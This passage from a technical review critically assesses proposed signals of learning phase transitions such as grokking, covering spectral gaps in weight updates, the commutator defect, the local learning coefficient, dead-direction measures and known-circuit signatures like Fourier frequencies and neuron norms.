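The early peak is also hard to interpret because it comes from so few checkpoints. With checkpoints every 200 steps, the value at step 600 uses only four. Two checkpoints always lie on a straight line, so the share starts at 100%. For a random walk, it averages about 75% with three checkpoints and 68% with four, then approaches 61% as more are added, so part of the later fall would have happened whatever the network was learning.

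### The spectrum of recent updates

A rolling window uses only the latest changes to the weights, whereas analysing the whole path mixes old movement with new. *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories* (Xu, 2026) describes a method that subtracts each checkpoint from the next and stacks the last W differences, usually ten, as the rows of a matrix. The matrix's singular values show how many directions the recent updates share. The method needs only the weights and takes little compute, because the singular values can be calculated from a W by W table of dot products between updates. Xu also found that storing about 100 random combinations of the weights per checkpoint, instead of all the weights, changed the result by only 6 to 7% on average.

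If two updates of length 1 are perpendicular, both singular values are 1. If their cosine similarity is 0.8, the singular values are √1.8 and √0.2, or about 1.34 and 0.45, because most of the movement is along the direction they share. The ratio between these values is 3. Xu places the boundary between coherent movement and the rest where the ratio between neighbouring singular values is largest.

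Changes in the learning rate can produce the same kind of gap. Two perpendicular updates with lengths 1 and 0.5 have singular values of 1 and 0.5, a ratio of 2, although they share no direction. Random matrix theory doesn't help separate the cases, because nearly every singular value in these windows lies far above the BBP threshold for noise. The number of dominant directions can also depend on the optimizer. According to *Spectral Edge Dynamics*, Xu's longer theoretical paper, the same small language model had two when trained with AdamW, the version of Adam with weight decay, and one when trained with Muon.

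The strongest claim in *Spectral Edge Dynamics* is that changes in the gap preceded every case of grokking. The runs covered Dyck, SCAN and several kinds of modular arithmetic, and grokking occurred in 24 of 24 runs with weight decay and 1 of 24 without. These counts show that weight decay was almost always necessary for grokking in these experiments, but not how often changes in the gap correctly predicted it.

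Xu also uses "preceded" in a weak sense. Xu compared the gap's highest value before grokking with its value at the grokking step, and counted a fall between the two as preceding grokking. This test has no rule for when the fall begins, so it gives no lead time, and any quantity that declines during training would pass it. The gap also declined in the Dyck and SCAN runs that never grokked. Xu argues that the decline there was gradual instead of sharp, but the test cannot check this, because those runs have no grokking step at which to make the comparison.

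Xu measured the gap between the second and third singular values as σ₂² − σ₃², which makes the falls look more informative than they are. On average, this gap fell 33-fold on Dyck, 43-fold on SCAN and 40-fold on modular arithmetic, but it would also fall 40-fold if all the updates became 6.3 times shorter without changing direction. Updates often do become shorter once a network has moved away from its random starting weights, so drift speed alone might explain much of the result. A ratio of singular values would not change if all the updates shortened by the same factor.

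The data are also sparse. The Dyck networks reached 95% accuracy within 600 to 1,400 steps, so the original checkpoint spacing left only three to seven updates to analyse. Xu retrained two of the six Dyck and SCAN runs with more frequent checkpoints, and those were the only two in which the gap fluctuated instead of falling steadily.

### Does the gap lead the loss in language models?

Xu applied the rolling window to two language models, with 51 million and 124 million weights. In four training runs of the smaller model on simple stories, the ratio of the second to the third singular value rose while the loss was falling fastest, reached a plateau, and collapsed at about step 7,500. The loss levelled off at the same time or one checkpoint later.

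Whether the ratio led or followed changes in the loss depended on the window length. With ten updates per window, the ratio followed the loss by one checkpoint. With 20 it led by one, and with 25 it led by four, though the correlation at 25 was only 0.15. The order reversed in a similar way in the larger model. Xu interprets this to mean that a longer window brings out slower trends, which makes the gap a leading indicator.

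A simpler explanation may be the way the windows are dated. Xu's notation labels each window by its first update. If the correlations use the same labels, a longer window includes updates from further in the future, so an apparent lead would grow even for a signal with no predictive value. Dating each window by its last update would show whether this is the cause, and windows would have to be dated this way in any case to monitor a model during training.

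In the smaller model, the basic speed of drift correlated with the loss about as well as the gap did. With ten updates per window, the gap had the stronger correlation in two runs and speed in the other two. In the larger model, the gap's correlation was stronger, at 0.87 compared with 0.60 for speed. But Xu had chosen which pair of singular values to use by looking for the strongest correlation with the loss. The pair that correlated most strongly in the smaller model had a correlation of only 0.21 in the larger one.

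The gap did change within 200 to 400 steps when Xu switched the larger model to a different dataset. But the learning rate schedule switched from a gradual decay to a constant rate at the same step, so the experiment can't show that the new data caused the change. Xu acknowledges that at this scale the gap has no practical advantage over measuring the loss directly, and argues that it is more useful in grokking, where the loss gives little warning.

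### The commutator defect

Xu's most consistent signal is data-dependent. The commutator defect measures how much the order of two training batches matters. Starting from the same weights, a researcher takes one step on batch A and then one on batch B, returns to the start, and takes the steps in the opposite order. The defect is the distance between the two endpoints divided by the product of the lengths of the two first steps:

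defect = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ · ‖ηg_B‖),

where g_A and g_B are the gradients of the two batches at the starting weights. If the gradients are the same everywhere, the order makes no difference and the defect is zero. When the loss surface is curved, the first step changes the gradient for the second.

Suppose a network has a single weight x, which starts at 0. Batch A has the loss ½(x − 1)² and batch B has the loss ³⁄₂(x + 1)². With a step size of 0.1, training on A and then B ends at −0.23, while training on B and then A ends at −0.17. The endpoints are 0.06 apart, and the first steps on A and B from x = 0 have lengths 0.1 and 0.3, so the defect is 0.06/(0.1 × 0.3) = 2.

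The order of the training examples always matters to some extent. *The Order Is The Message* attributes about 85% of the accumulated gradient norm in each epoch to this order, including in runs that never generalized. A useful signal therefore has to come from a change in the defect. Xu measured the defect every 100 to 500 steps on several pairs of batches and took the median. The onset is the first step at which this median exceeds both 20 and ten times its initial value.

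Xu calls the defect normalized for scale, but it still depends on the size of the gradients. To a close approximation,

defect ≈ ‖H_B g_A − H_A g_B‖ / (‖g_A‖ · ‖g_B‖),

where H_A and H_B are the curvatures of the two losses. Each term in the numerator has one gradient in it, while the denominator has two. In the one-weight example, moving the best values of x from 1 and −1 to 0.1 and −0.1 makes both gradients ten times smaller and leaves the curvatures unchanged. The defect rises from 2 to 20.

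A network's gradients usually shrink as it fits its training data, so the defect could rise because the network has finished memorizing. In classification, the curvature often shrinks too, which would offset some of the rise. Plotting the gradient norms next to the defect would show how much of the rise comes from the shrinking gradients.

### Leads, misses and false alarms

In the modular arithmetic study, the onset came 600 to 1,600 steps before grokking in all 12 runs at the standard learning rate. Those networks reached 90% test accuracy, the threshold for grokking, after roughly 1,900 to 3,400 steps. On SCAN, 12 of 13 runs grokked, and the onset came first in 11 of them. The other run that grokked did so at step 2,500 without any onset. On Dyck, 15 of 16 runs grokked, and Xu's list of individual runs shows an onset before grokking in all 15.

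These leads become much shorter with the lower accuracy threshold. The table shows the six runs for which Xu gives both dates.

| Run | Defect onset | 98% accuracy, sustained | Lead | First reaches 95% | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck, seed 42 | 200 | 2,900 | 2,700 | 600 | 400 |
| Dyck, seed 137 | 200 | 4,400 | 4,200 | 1,400 | 1,200 |
| Dyck, seed 2024 | 200 | 7,500 | 7,300 | 1,000 | 800 |
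| SCAN, seed 42 | 700 | 6,500 | 5,800 | 3,000 | 2,300 |
| SCAN, seed 137 | 1,700 | 7,000 | 5,300 | 4,000 | 2,300 |
| SCAN, seed 2024 | 1,000 | 7,200 | 6,200 | 2,500 | 1,500 |

The defect still comes first in every row, unlike the first principal component. But the leads are 2.3 to 9 times shorter. In one Dyck run at a high learning rate, test accuracy first passed 98% at step 900, the same step as the defect's onset. Accuracy then swung above and below that threshold until step 11,900, so Xu records a lead of 11,000 steps.

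False alarms are a bigger concern. Two of the six modular operations never met the criterion for grokking, yet the defect grew 30- to 50-fold during training on them, past the tenfold threshold. Xu concludes that a rise in the defect is necessary but not sufficient for grokking. Test accuracy on these operations reached up to 78% in some conditions, so a few of the alarms may have coincided with partial generalization.

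For Dyck and SCAN, Xu reports no false positives among six control runs without weight decay. As with the rolling-window gap, this means that none of the controls grokked. Calculating a false-alarm rate would require counting the controls in which the defect crossed its threshold. The lists of individual runs also leave out the two runs with weight decay that did not grok. Those two would be especially informative because they had the same training settings as the runs that grokked.

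### Changing the defect directly

Xu also intervened in training to test whether the defect plays a causal role. One intervention pushed the weights once along the difference between the two endpoints. Another repeatedly added noise perpendicular to the gradient. A third kept only the part of each update that lay within the main directions of an earlier run, and a fourth penalized the part outside those directions without removing it completely.

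On Dyck, the single push reduced the time to grok from about 2,900 steps to 1,500, and restricting the updates raised it to 4,500. On SCAN, the push prevented grokking within the training budget. Neither the push nor the noise had any effect on modular arithmetic, but both ways of suppressing movement outside the main directions prevented grokking there. On Dyck and SCAN, suppression delayed or prevented grokking.

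The SCAN speed-up is less impressive than Xu's figure of 32% suggests. With added noise, the network grokked at about 8,500 steps, 11% sooner than the fastest of the three ordinary runs. Those runs took between 9,500 and 17,500 steps, so the improvement was much smaller than the differences among them.

The suppression experiments are also hard to interpret because they remove most of each weight update, keeping only the part along a few main directions per matrix. This would probably slow learning even if the defect had no causal role.

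Xu's geometric account has a similar weakness. In modular arithmetic, the difference between the two endpoints was almost exactly perpendicular to the main directions of training, which Xu takes as evidence that curvature builds up outside the path. But a random vector would also be almost perpendicular to them, because with 24 main directions among 290,000 weights, it would have only about 0.9% of its length along them. The actual difference had two to three times that much.

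### Forecasting from the lead-time law

On SCAN, Xu fitted the lead times with a power law,

lead = 0.149 t^1.18,

where t is the step at which the network groks. The fit accounts for 99% of the variance in the logarithms of the lead times. Since the exponent is greater than 1, Xu argues that slower training gives proportionally earlier warning. The exponents for Dyck and modular arithmetic are 1.13 and 1.27.

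The law can't hold for long runs. The lead can't exceed t, because that would put the onset before training started, but 0.149 t^1.18 exceeds t beyond about 39,000 steps. One of the SCAN runs in the fit grokked at 115,000 steps. The formula gives it a lead of about 140,000 steps, while the actual lead was 112,000. The Dyck formula, 0.239 t^1.132, has the same problem beyond about 51,000 steps, and one Dyck run grokked at 68,000.

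The exponent is high because the onset time varied much less than the time to grok. On SCAN, the onset always came between steps 700 and 3,000, while the time to grok ranged from 1,700 to 115,000 steps. The lead is the difference between the two, so in long runs it is almost the same as the time to grok. An alarm that went off at step 1,000 in all 11 runs, without measuring anything, would follow nearly the same law. The same fitting procedure would give it an exponent of 1.21, slightly higher than the one Xu found.

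The formula also requires the answer as its input. To make a forecast, an observer who sees the onset has to solve

onset = t − 0.149 t^1.18

for t. An onset at step 1,000 gives two solutions, one near 2,600 steps and the other near 33,000. The three SCAN runs whose onset came at step 1,000 grokked at steps 1,800, 7,200 and 14,500. The right-hand side never exceeds about 2,400, so for an onset at step 3,000, as in the slowest run, the equation has no solution.

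Knowing the learning rate narrows the range of likely grokking times, but not enough for a precise forecast. Two SCAN runs with the same learning rate both had onset at step 1,500, but one grokked at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000. In modular arithmetic, Xu found that the time to grok is roughly inversely proportional to the learning rate, so a forecast based on the defect would have to beat one based on the learning rate alone.

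## The shape of the loss around the weights: the local learning coefficient

Two checkpoints can have the same loss but differ in how much their weights can change without raising it. Suppose one network has a hidden unit whose outgoing weights are all zero. Nothing that unit computes reaches the output, so its incoming weights can take any value without affecting the loss. In another network with the same loss, every unit contributes to the output, and changing almost any weight raises the loss. The loss is more degenerate around the first network, meaning that more changes to the weights leave the loss nearly the same.

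The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures this degeneracy. A lower LLC means the weights can change in more ways without raising the loss much. The LLC comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models where different weights can produce the same outputs. If a network builds a new mechanism or simplifies an old one, the number of weights that matter should change, so researchers have used the LLC to look for stages in training.

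### The volume of low-loss weights

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the LLC through a volume. They start from a local minimum of the loss and take all nearby settings of the weights whose loss is at most ε higher. The volume V(ε) of this set shrinks as ε does. In the simplest case, for small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ,

where c is a constant and λ is the LLC. (The general formula also contains a power of the logarithm of ε.)

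With a single weight w and a loss of w², the loss is at most ε when w is between −√ε and √ε. This interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. With a loss of w⁴, the length is 2ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. At ε = 0.0001, the two intervals have lengths 0.02 and 0.2. Making ε 10,000 times smaller shrinks the first interval by a factor of 100 and the second by a factor of 10.

An unused weight contributes 0, because its interval does not shrink. When the loss is a sum of separate terms for each weight, the contributions add up, so w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ has an LLC of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1. If the loss is quadratic in all d weights, the LLC is d/2, its highest possible value.

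Steepness has no effect on the LLC. The interval for 100w² is a tenth as long as the one for w², but it shrinks at the same rate, so λ is still 1/2. Curvature measures, which use the second derivative, differ between w² and 100w². They are zero at the minimum for both w⁴ and an unused weight, although the LLC differs between those two.

Lau and colleagues prove that the LLC also stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates, including the rescaling of successive layers that Mason-Williams and colleagues describe.

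### Estimating the LLC by sampling

Nobody can calculate the volume directly in a network with millions of weights, so Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC by sampling weights near the checkpoint and measuring how much the loss rises.

1. Start at the checkpoint w* and compute the gradient g of the loss on a random batch of examples.
2. Change the weights by (s/2)[γ(w* − w) − nβg] plus random noise of variance s. Here s is the step size, γ is the strength of a pull back toward the checkpoint, n is the number of training examples, and β is 1/ln n.
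3. Repeat this hundreds or thousands of times, recording the loss at each step. Discard the early steps, in which the loss is still rising.
4. Average the recorded losses, subtract the loss at the checkpoint, and multiply by nβ.

Multiplying by nβ gives the right answer for the one-weight examples. Without the pull, the sampler visits each value of w with a probability proportional to exp(−nβ × loss). The average loss is then 1/(2nβ) when the loss is w² and 1/(4nβ) when it is w⁴, so the estimates are 1/2 and 1/4. With 10,000 training examples, nβ is about 1,086, and the loss rises on average by 0.00046 for w² and 0.00023 for w⁴.

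Every step needs examples to compute the gradient and the loss, so the LLC depends on the data. A mechanism that has no effect on the chosen examples doesn't change the estimate.

Lau and colleagues checked their LLC estimates on deep linear networks, for which the true value is known, and found them accurate for networks with up to 100 million weights. For most other networks the true value is unknown, so researchers can only compare estimates made under the same conditions. In an image classifier, Lau and colleagues found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were associated with a lower LLC and better test accuracy. They compared separate runs, but the results suggest that changing these settings during a run could also change the LLC.

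### Settings that change the answer

According to Lau and colleagues, the step size matters most. If it is too small, the sampler explores too little and the estimate is too low, while too large a step makes the estimate too high or causes the calculation to fail. Too few steps also give a low estimate. If the pull toward the checkpoint is too weak, the sampler can reach weights with a lower loss than the checkpoint's, which can make the estimate negative. This is a particular risk during training because the checkpoint is usually not at a minimum.

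Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, got stable estimates throughout training by using a sufficiently strong pull. But a strong pull makes the estimate depend on steepness. For a loss of aw², the expected estimate is

1 / (2 + γ/(a nβ)).

Hoogland and colleagues describe settings of γ = 100 and nβ = 21.7 for a small language model. With these settings, the estimated LLC would be 0.15 for a loss of w², 0.49 for 100w² and 0.002 for 0.01w², although the true LLC is 1/2 in all three cases. A rise in the estimate could therefore mean that the loss has become steeper in the same directions while the LLC itself stayed the same.

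The estimate can also miss directions that have very little effect on the loss. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, fitted polynomials of degree up to 1,000. Different coefficients always give different polynomials, so the LLC should be about half the number of coefficients, but the estimates were lower. A likely reason is that the inputs were restricted to an interval such as −0.5 to 0.5. Since 0.5 to the power 100 is about 10⁻³⁰, the hundredth coefficient has too small an effect for the sampler to detect. Lakkapragada suggests instead that different polynomials can match on such an interval, but this can't be right, since two different polynomials never agree on a whole interval.

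Sampling also takes a lot of compute. Hoogland and colleagues needed about 200 GPU-hours to estimate the LLC at every checkpoint of a model with three million weights, though with fewer sampling chains they reduced this to about two TPU-hours per training run.

### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues used the LLC to divide training into stages for a two-layer language model and a smaller transformer, with about 50,000 weights, that learned linear regression in context. Each input to the smaller model contained several example pairs from a new linear rule, and the model had to predict the next output.

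They smoothed each LLC curve and placed a stage boundary wherever the curve was nearly flat on a logarithmic time scale. Then they looked for changes in the model's behaviour and structure within each stage.

| Model | Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | Predicts the next token from the current one |
| Language | 900–6,500 | Uses token positions and learns common short phrases |
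| Language | 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token form |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form and in-context learning appears |
| Language | After 17,000 | None found |
| Regression | 0–1,000 | Learns the best prediction that ignores the examples |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to use the examples |
| Regression | 40,000–126,000 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs |
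| Regression | 126,000–320,000 | Continues to get worse on such inputs |
| Regression | After 320,000 | None found |

Other training seeds gave similar divisions. The LLC sometimes fell as the models learned. This happened in the language model's third stage, while part of the induction mechanism was forming, and in the regression model's third and fourth stages.

The third and fourth stages of the regression model's training are the best example of a change that the ordinary loss would not show. The model was becoming more fragile, but its performance on typical sequences kept improving. During these stages, many of the scale factors in its final normalization layer fell to zero, which made the output insensitive to many other weights. Hoogland and colleagues think this explains part of the fall in the LLC. Someone who knew to check these scale factors could have detected the collapse without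 data, by counting how many were close to zero.

The match between stages and capabilities is weaker evidence than it looks in the table, because Hoogland and colleagues found the boundaries first and then searched for changes to go with them. A model that is learning many things would probably show some change in most intervals as long as these stages. Comparing their boundaries with randomly placed ones would show how much the LLC contributes.

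The boundaries are also hard to use as warnings. The one at step 8,500 came before in-context learning, but an observer can recognize a plateau only after the curve has started to move again. Another measurement gave an earlier sign. In the second stage, the attention heads that later did induction began reading from and writing to shared directions, before the model's outputs or attention patterns measurably changed.

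The published version, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2025), makes a weaker claim. Its title drops "drives", and its abstract describes the results as "suggestive evidence" of a link. The weaker claim fits the experiments better, because they did not test whether changing the degeneracy would change development.

### Coefficients for single heads

The LLC of a whole network does not show which part changed. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) measures the LLC for parts of a network and with different kinds of data. The sampler measures the LLC of one attention head by changing only that head's weights. Using computer code as the data instead of general text, for example, then gives an estimate of how many of the head's weights matter for code.

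This could help to identify a new capability, because a head whose coefficient rises on code but not on other text is probably learning something specific to code. But somebody has to choose which kinds of text to compare, and an unexpected capability could involve none of them.

The coefficients for separate parts also don't generally add up to the coefficient for the whole. For example, when the loss is w₁²w₂⁴ and both weights are 0, each weight has a coefficient of 0 on its own, because the loss stays at zero as long as the other weight is fixed at 0. The LLC of the pair is 1/4. Measuring one component at a time can therefore miss a dependence between components.

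### Which solution is preferred, and when the network reaches it

Singular learning theory also offers an explanation of grokking. It gives each low-loss region of weights, or basin, a free energy of approximately

F = nL + λ ln n,

where L is the lowest loss in the basin. A Bayesian learner, which weighs every setting of the weights by how well it explains the data, favours basins with low free energy. If two basins fit 1,000 examples equally well and their LLCs differ by 2, it favours the one with the lower LLC by 1,000², or a million to one.

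This ranking doesn't predict when the switch happens. The formula describes what happens as the number of examples grows, whereas in grokking the data are fixed and the network changes over training steps. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) therefore propose that the LLC determines which basin is statistically preferred, while the optimizer determines when the network gets there.

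They studied modular addition in two-layer networks whose hidden units square their inputs. For a modulus of p, each hidden unit has 2p incoming weights and p outgoing ones. Doubling the incoming weights and dividing the outgoing ones by four leaves the output unchanged, so 3p − 1 independent directions remain. With K hidden units, and if none of them duplicates another, the LLC of the generalizing solution is

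λ = K(3p − 1)/2.

In their experiments, the final LLC did grow linearly with both p and K.

However, the paper's formulas do not show that generalizing solutions have the lower LLC. With p = 53 and K = 1,024, the formula above for generalizing solutions gives 80,896. The formula for memorizing solutions gives at most pK/2, or 27,136, while the paper's explanation requires the memorizing value to be higher. The two values aren't really comparable, because the memorizing formula treats the first layer as frozen and counts only directions in the second. A generalizing network could also have a much lower LLC if many of its units were duplicates. Experiments are therefore needed to determine which kind of solution has the lower LLC.

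The experimental evidence is better. Cullen and colleagues trained 100 networks of this size from different random seeds and estimated the LLC from the training data alone. On average, the estimate rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on unseen questions increased sharply, while training accuracy barely changed. We would expect this fall if the networks were moving to a simpler solution.

The trace of the Hessian (the sum of the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight) followed nearly the same course as the LLC until accuracy levelled off, after which the LLC kept falling and the trace began to rise. Both measures peaked before the networks generalized, so the peak does not depend on the subtler kinds of degeneracy that only the LLC can measure. In the regression transformer, however, Hoogland and colleagues found that Hessian measures did not show the clear stage boundaries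 they saw in the LLC. Differences in the strength of the pull might explain some of this discrepancy, because a very strong pull makes the LLC estimate nearly proportional to the trace.

The curves for the quadratic networks are averages over 100 runs, so they also don't show how often the peak came first in individual runs.

Lakkapragada tested whether free energy could explain the timing of grokking. Of 500 small networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked. The time from memorizing to generalizing was related to the change in free energy in the expected direction, but only weakly. In a second set of very small networks, even the direction of the relationship depended on how Lakkapragada identified the transitions. The calculation uses the LLC after grokking, so it could not have forecast the timing even if the relationship had been stronger.

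### A cheaper substitute

*Dead-Direction Signatures* (Shirodkar and Narayanan, 2026) proposes measures that don't require sampling. The measures detect dead directions, along which the loss rises more slowly than a quadratic near the minimum. If the loss rises as w²ᵏ, where w is the distance from the minimum along a direction, that direction contributes 1/(2k) to the LLC. An ordinary direction (k = 1) therefore contributes 1/2, while a dead direction with k = 2 contributes 1/4.

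Near such a minimum, some activations and gradients in a layer should almost vanish. Shirodkar and Narayanan measure this in three ways, all of which need data. The first is the smallest singular value of the layer's activations. The second is the smallest positive eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the layer's gradients. The third is the sum of the logarithms of all that matrix's positive eigenvalues, which they call the log-volume.

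They first tested these measures on 14 linear networks with known LLCs, then on transformers of four widths trained on modular addition. The table gives rank correlations. A correlation of 1 means that two quantities put the networks in the same order, and −1 means that the order is reversed.

| Measure | With the true LLC, 14 linear networks | With width, 101 transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest gradient eigenvalue | −0.98 | −0.88 |
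| Gradient log-volume | −0.94 | −0.97 |
| Smallest activation singular value | 0.89 | −0.65 |
| Sampled LLC | 0.98 | about −0.1 |
| Hidden width × rank of the task | 0.99 | – |

The correlations for the linear networks are high, but multiplying two numbers known before training gave even higher ones. Shirodkar and Narayanan acknowledge this and treat the test as a minimum requirement. They report that the sampled LLC came within about 1% of the true values on average, but they had tuned the sampler to those values.

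Counting dead directions is a harder test than detecting them. In deep linear networks approaching a minimum with two, three or four dead directions, the gradient log-volume should fall two, three or four times as fast as with one. The measured ratios were 2.0, 3.1 and 4.0. The smallest eigenvalue fell at the same rate in every case, so it could be used to detect dead directions but not to count them.

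In the transformers, the measures that need little compute changed by many orders of magnitude with width, while the LLC estimates showed almost no trend, even after nine times as much sampling at one width. Shirodkar and Narayanan present this difference as an advantage of their measures, but nobody knows the true LLC of these networks. A measure's change with width is not evidence that it tracks degeneracy, since width is known in advance and affects many properties of a matrix.

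The measures also diverged during training. In 30 networks learning sparse parity, the smallest activation singular value fell by about seven orders of magnitude from before grokking to well after it, while the LLC levelled off. Shirodkar and Narayanan tested their theory on a part of this fall that came after grokking, so measuring it would at best confirm that the network had already generalized.

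The faster measures are therefore not a proven replacement for the LLC, though they take much less computing. On one parity checkpoint, the gradient measures took about 1/300 of the time the LLC took, and the activation measure about 1/130. For very wide layers, calculating all the gradient eigenvalues also takes a lot of computing.

*Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) describes a way to measure k for each dead direction, which splits the single LLC into separate contributions. In transformers with LayerNorm, one dead direction can be computed from the layer's scale factors without any data. But this direction comes from LayerNorm's subtraction of the mean, so it exists before the network has learned anything.

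## Signatures of a known circuit

The weights in a circuit, the set of weights that carries out one computation, can double in size without visibly changing any total for the whole network. Take a network with 100 million weights whose root-mean-square size is 0.02. Its norm is 0.02 × √100,000,000 = 200. If the weights in a circuit of 100,000 double in size, the squared norm of the network rises from 40,000 to 40,120 and the norm from 200 to 200.3, or about 0.15%. Weight decay that shrinks all the weights by a thousandth per step would cancel that increase in two steps.

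Measuring the norm of each layer or attention head separately reduces this dilution. If all 100,000 weights are in one matrix of a million weights, the norm of that matrix rises from 20 to 22.8, or 14%. But a circuit can span several layers, and a thousand measurements give a thousand chances of a false alarm. A larger norm also doesn't show what the matrix has learned.

A researcher who knows what the circuit looks like can limit the measurement to the pattern it would produce. This can reveal a pattern too weak to show up in the singular values, as the earlier random-matrix example showed. Researchers have worked out what to look for in a few well-studied cases.

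### A few frequencies in modular addition

The transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained adds numbers by turning them into angles. For a frequency k, its embedding matrix stores the cosine and sine of 2πka/113 for each number a. Later layers combine the values for two numbers with identities such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y,

which gives the cosine and sine of the angle for a + b. Each possible answer c then gets a score proportional to cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is highest for the right answer. Sums wrap around automatically, because adding 113 brings the angle back to where it was.

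With a single frequency, the right answer scores 1 and the highest-scoring wrong answer 0.998, a very small margin. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and wrong answers that score well at one usually score badly at another. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer about 2.6.

A Fourier transform of the embedding matrix along the 113 numbers reveals these frequencies without any data. It measures how strongly the matrix varies at each of 56 frequencies. In a random matrix, each frequency would have about 1.8% of the total energy (the sum of squares, excluding the constant part). In the trained network, only six frequencies had appreciable size, and later layers used five of them.

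The Fourier reading identifies the capability, which singular values can't do. The combined matrix from the network's hidden units to its answer scores had a rank of about 10, with one cosine and one sine direction for each of the five frequencies. Its spectrum would therefore show about ten large values, but nothing to connect them with addition. But to use the Fourier reading, the observer has to know which number each input symbol stands for. If the symbols were in a random order, the transform would look like noise, although the network and its singular values would be the same. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends this work to other group operations, also notes that Fourier transforms are specific to modular addition.

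### Which measures changed first

Nanda and colleagues divided training into memorization (up to epoch 1,400), circuit formation (to 9,400) and cleanup (to 14,000). They tracked two losses. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the network's outputs. Excluded loss, which they measured on the training questions, is the loss when those frequencies are removed.

| Measure | Needs data? | Circuit formation | Cleanup |
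|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded loss | Yes | Rises | Levels off |
| Restricted loss | Yes | Starts to fall | Keeps falling |
| Concentration of Fourier frequencies | No | No sharp rise | Rises sharply |
| Sum of squared weights | No | Falls smoothly | Falls sharply |
| Test loss | Yes | Stays high | Drops suddenly |

During memorization, excluded loss fell along with training loss, so the network was not yet relying on the key frequencies. In the next phase, training loss stayed flat while excluded loss rose, so the network was giving the same answers to the training questions but relying more and more on the general method. Test loss dropped only during cleanup, when weight decay removed the rest of the memorized solution.

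The clearest early signs came from measures that require both data and the key frequencies of the finished network. The concentration measure can be computed from the weights alone, without knowing which frequencies will become key, but it rose sharply in the same phase that test loss dropped.

The delay may come from how this measure works. It is a Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all frequencies are equally strong and close to 1 when a few dominate. If all 56 frequencies start at strength 1 and five of them triple, the coefficient rises only from 0 to 0.14. If the other 51 then shrink to 0.1, it rises to 0.66. Most of the increase comes from the other frequencies shrinking, after the useful ones have grown.

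*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes a similar process in two-layer networks, where weight decay prunes the frequencies that the network doesn't use.

### Hidden progress on parity

In sparse parity, each input is a string of bits with values 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of a few of them. With three relevant bits, knowing any two gives no information about the answer. A network could therefore seem to search at random until it finds the right three.

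Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) showed in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that training makes steady progress that the loss doesn't reveal. They trained many kinds of network on fresh examples at every step, so memorization played no part. The loss typically stayed flat for a long time and then fell quickly, but the weights on the input bits that determined the answer grew throughout.

They also analysed a simplified network exactly. It divides the bits into groups with one relevant bit each, computes a weighted sum for each group, and multiplies the sums. With full-data gradients, each relevant weight grows at a rate proportional to the product of the other relevant weights, and the irrelevant weights don't change. For three groups, with every weight starting at 1, each relevant weight w follows dw/dt = w² in suitable units of time, so w = 1/(1 − t). With 100 bits per group, their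 equations give the following error rates.

| Share of training time | Relevant weights | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 49.97% |
| 50% | 2 | 49.8% |
| 80% | 5 | 47% |
| 90% | 10 | 34% |
| 95% | 20 | 6% |

Halfway through, the relevant weights have doubled, but the network still does barely better than guessing because the 99 other weights in each group obscure their effect.

An observer who doesn't know which bits are relevant can still measure the largest change in any single weight since the start of training. Barak and colleagues justify this by comparing the weights with random walks. Suppose each of 50 weights changes randomly by about s per step, and those on the relevant bits also get a steady push of s/20. After 100 steps, the push has moved them by 5s, while the largest random movement is about 25s. The two are equal after about 2,500 steps, and after 10,000 the push has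 moved the relevant weights by 500s, twice the largest random movement.

In their experiments, this measure rose well above the level expected from random walks while the loss was still flat. It uses only the weights, and in the first layer it also identifies the relevant bits, because each weight there belongs to a particular input. Weights in deeper layers don't correspond to particular inputs in this way. In a language model, many weights would also move steadily for unrelated reasons, so it would be hard to attribute the largest movement to one new capability.

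Barak and colleagues make only a modest claim for such measures, counting any quantity that helps predict when training will succeed. They note that the step number would qualify for a program that checks possible answers in a fixed order.

### Six neurons out of a thousand

In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) studied parity with a fixed training set, where the network first memorizes and then groks. Their network had 1,000 hidden neurons and learned from 1,000 strings of 40 bits, of which only three bits were relevant. To find the neurons that mattered, they removed neurons in order of incoming weight, smallest first, for as long as the network's predictions stayed the same. After grokking, only six neurons remained in three of the five runs and eight in the other two.

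The norms of these neurons were similar to those of the others until slightly before grokking, then grew rapidly while the rest decayed. The total norm could easily hide this. If 1,000 neurons start with equal norms, and six double while the others shrink by 1%, the total falls by 0.1%.

Merrill and colleagues identified the important neurons in the finished network and then traced them back through training. Someone monitoring the run could instead list the largest neuron norms at each checkpoint. But the neurons that were active during memorization also grew slightly before decaying, so growth in a few neurons could be a false alarm.

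Knowing the task doesn't fully determine which circuit to look for. A circuit with four neurons can compute the parity of three bits, but none of the five runs produced it. The circuits they produced match two other constructions in size, one of which has a neuron for each of the eight combinations of three bits.

### When one attention head reads another

The best-studied circuit in language models continues repeated text. After a passage containing "Ada Lovelace", it predicts "Lovelace" the next time "Ada" appears. It uses two attention heads in different layers. At the position of "Lovelace", the earlier head records that the previous word was "Ada". When "Ada" appears again, the later head, called the induction head, attends to the position with that record and copies "Lovelace" from it.

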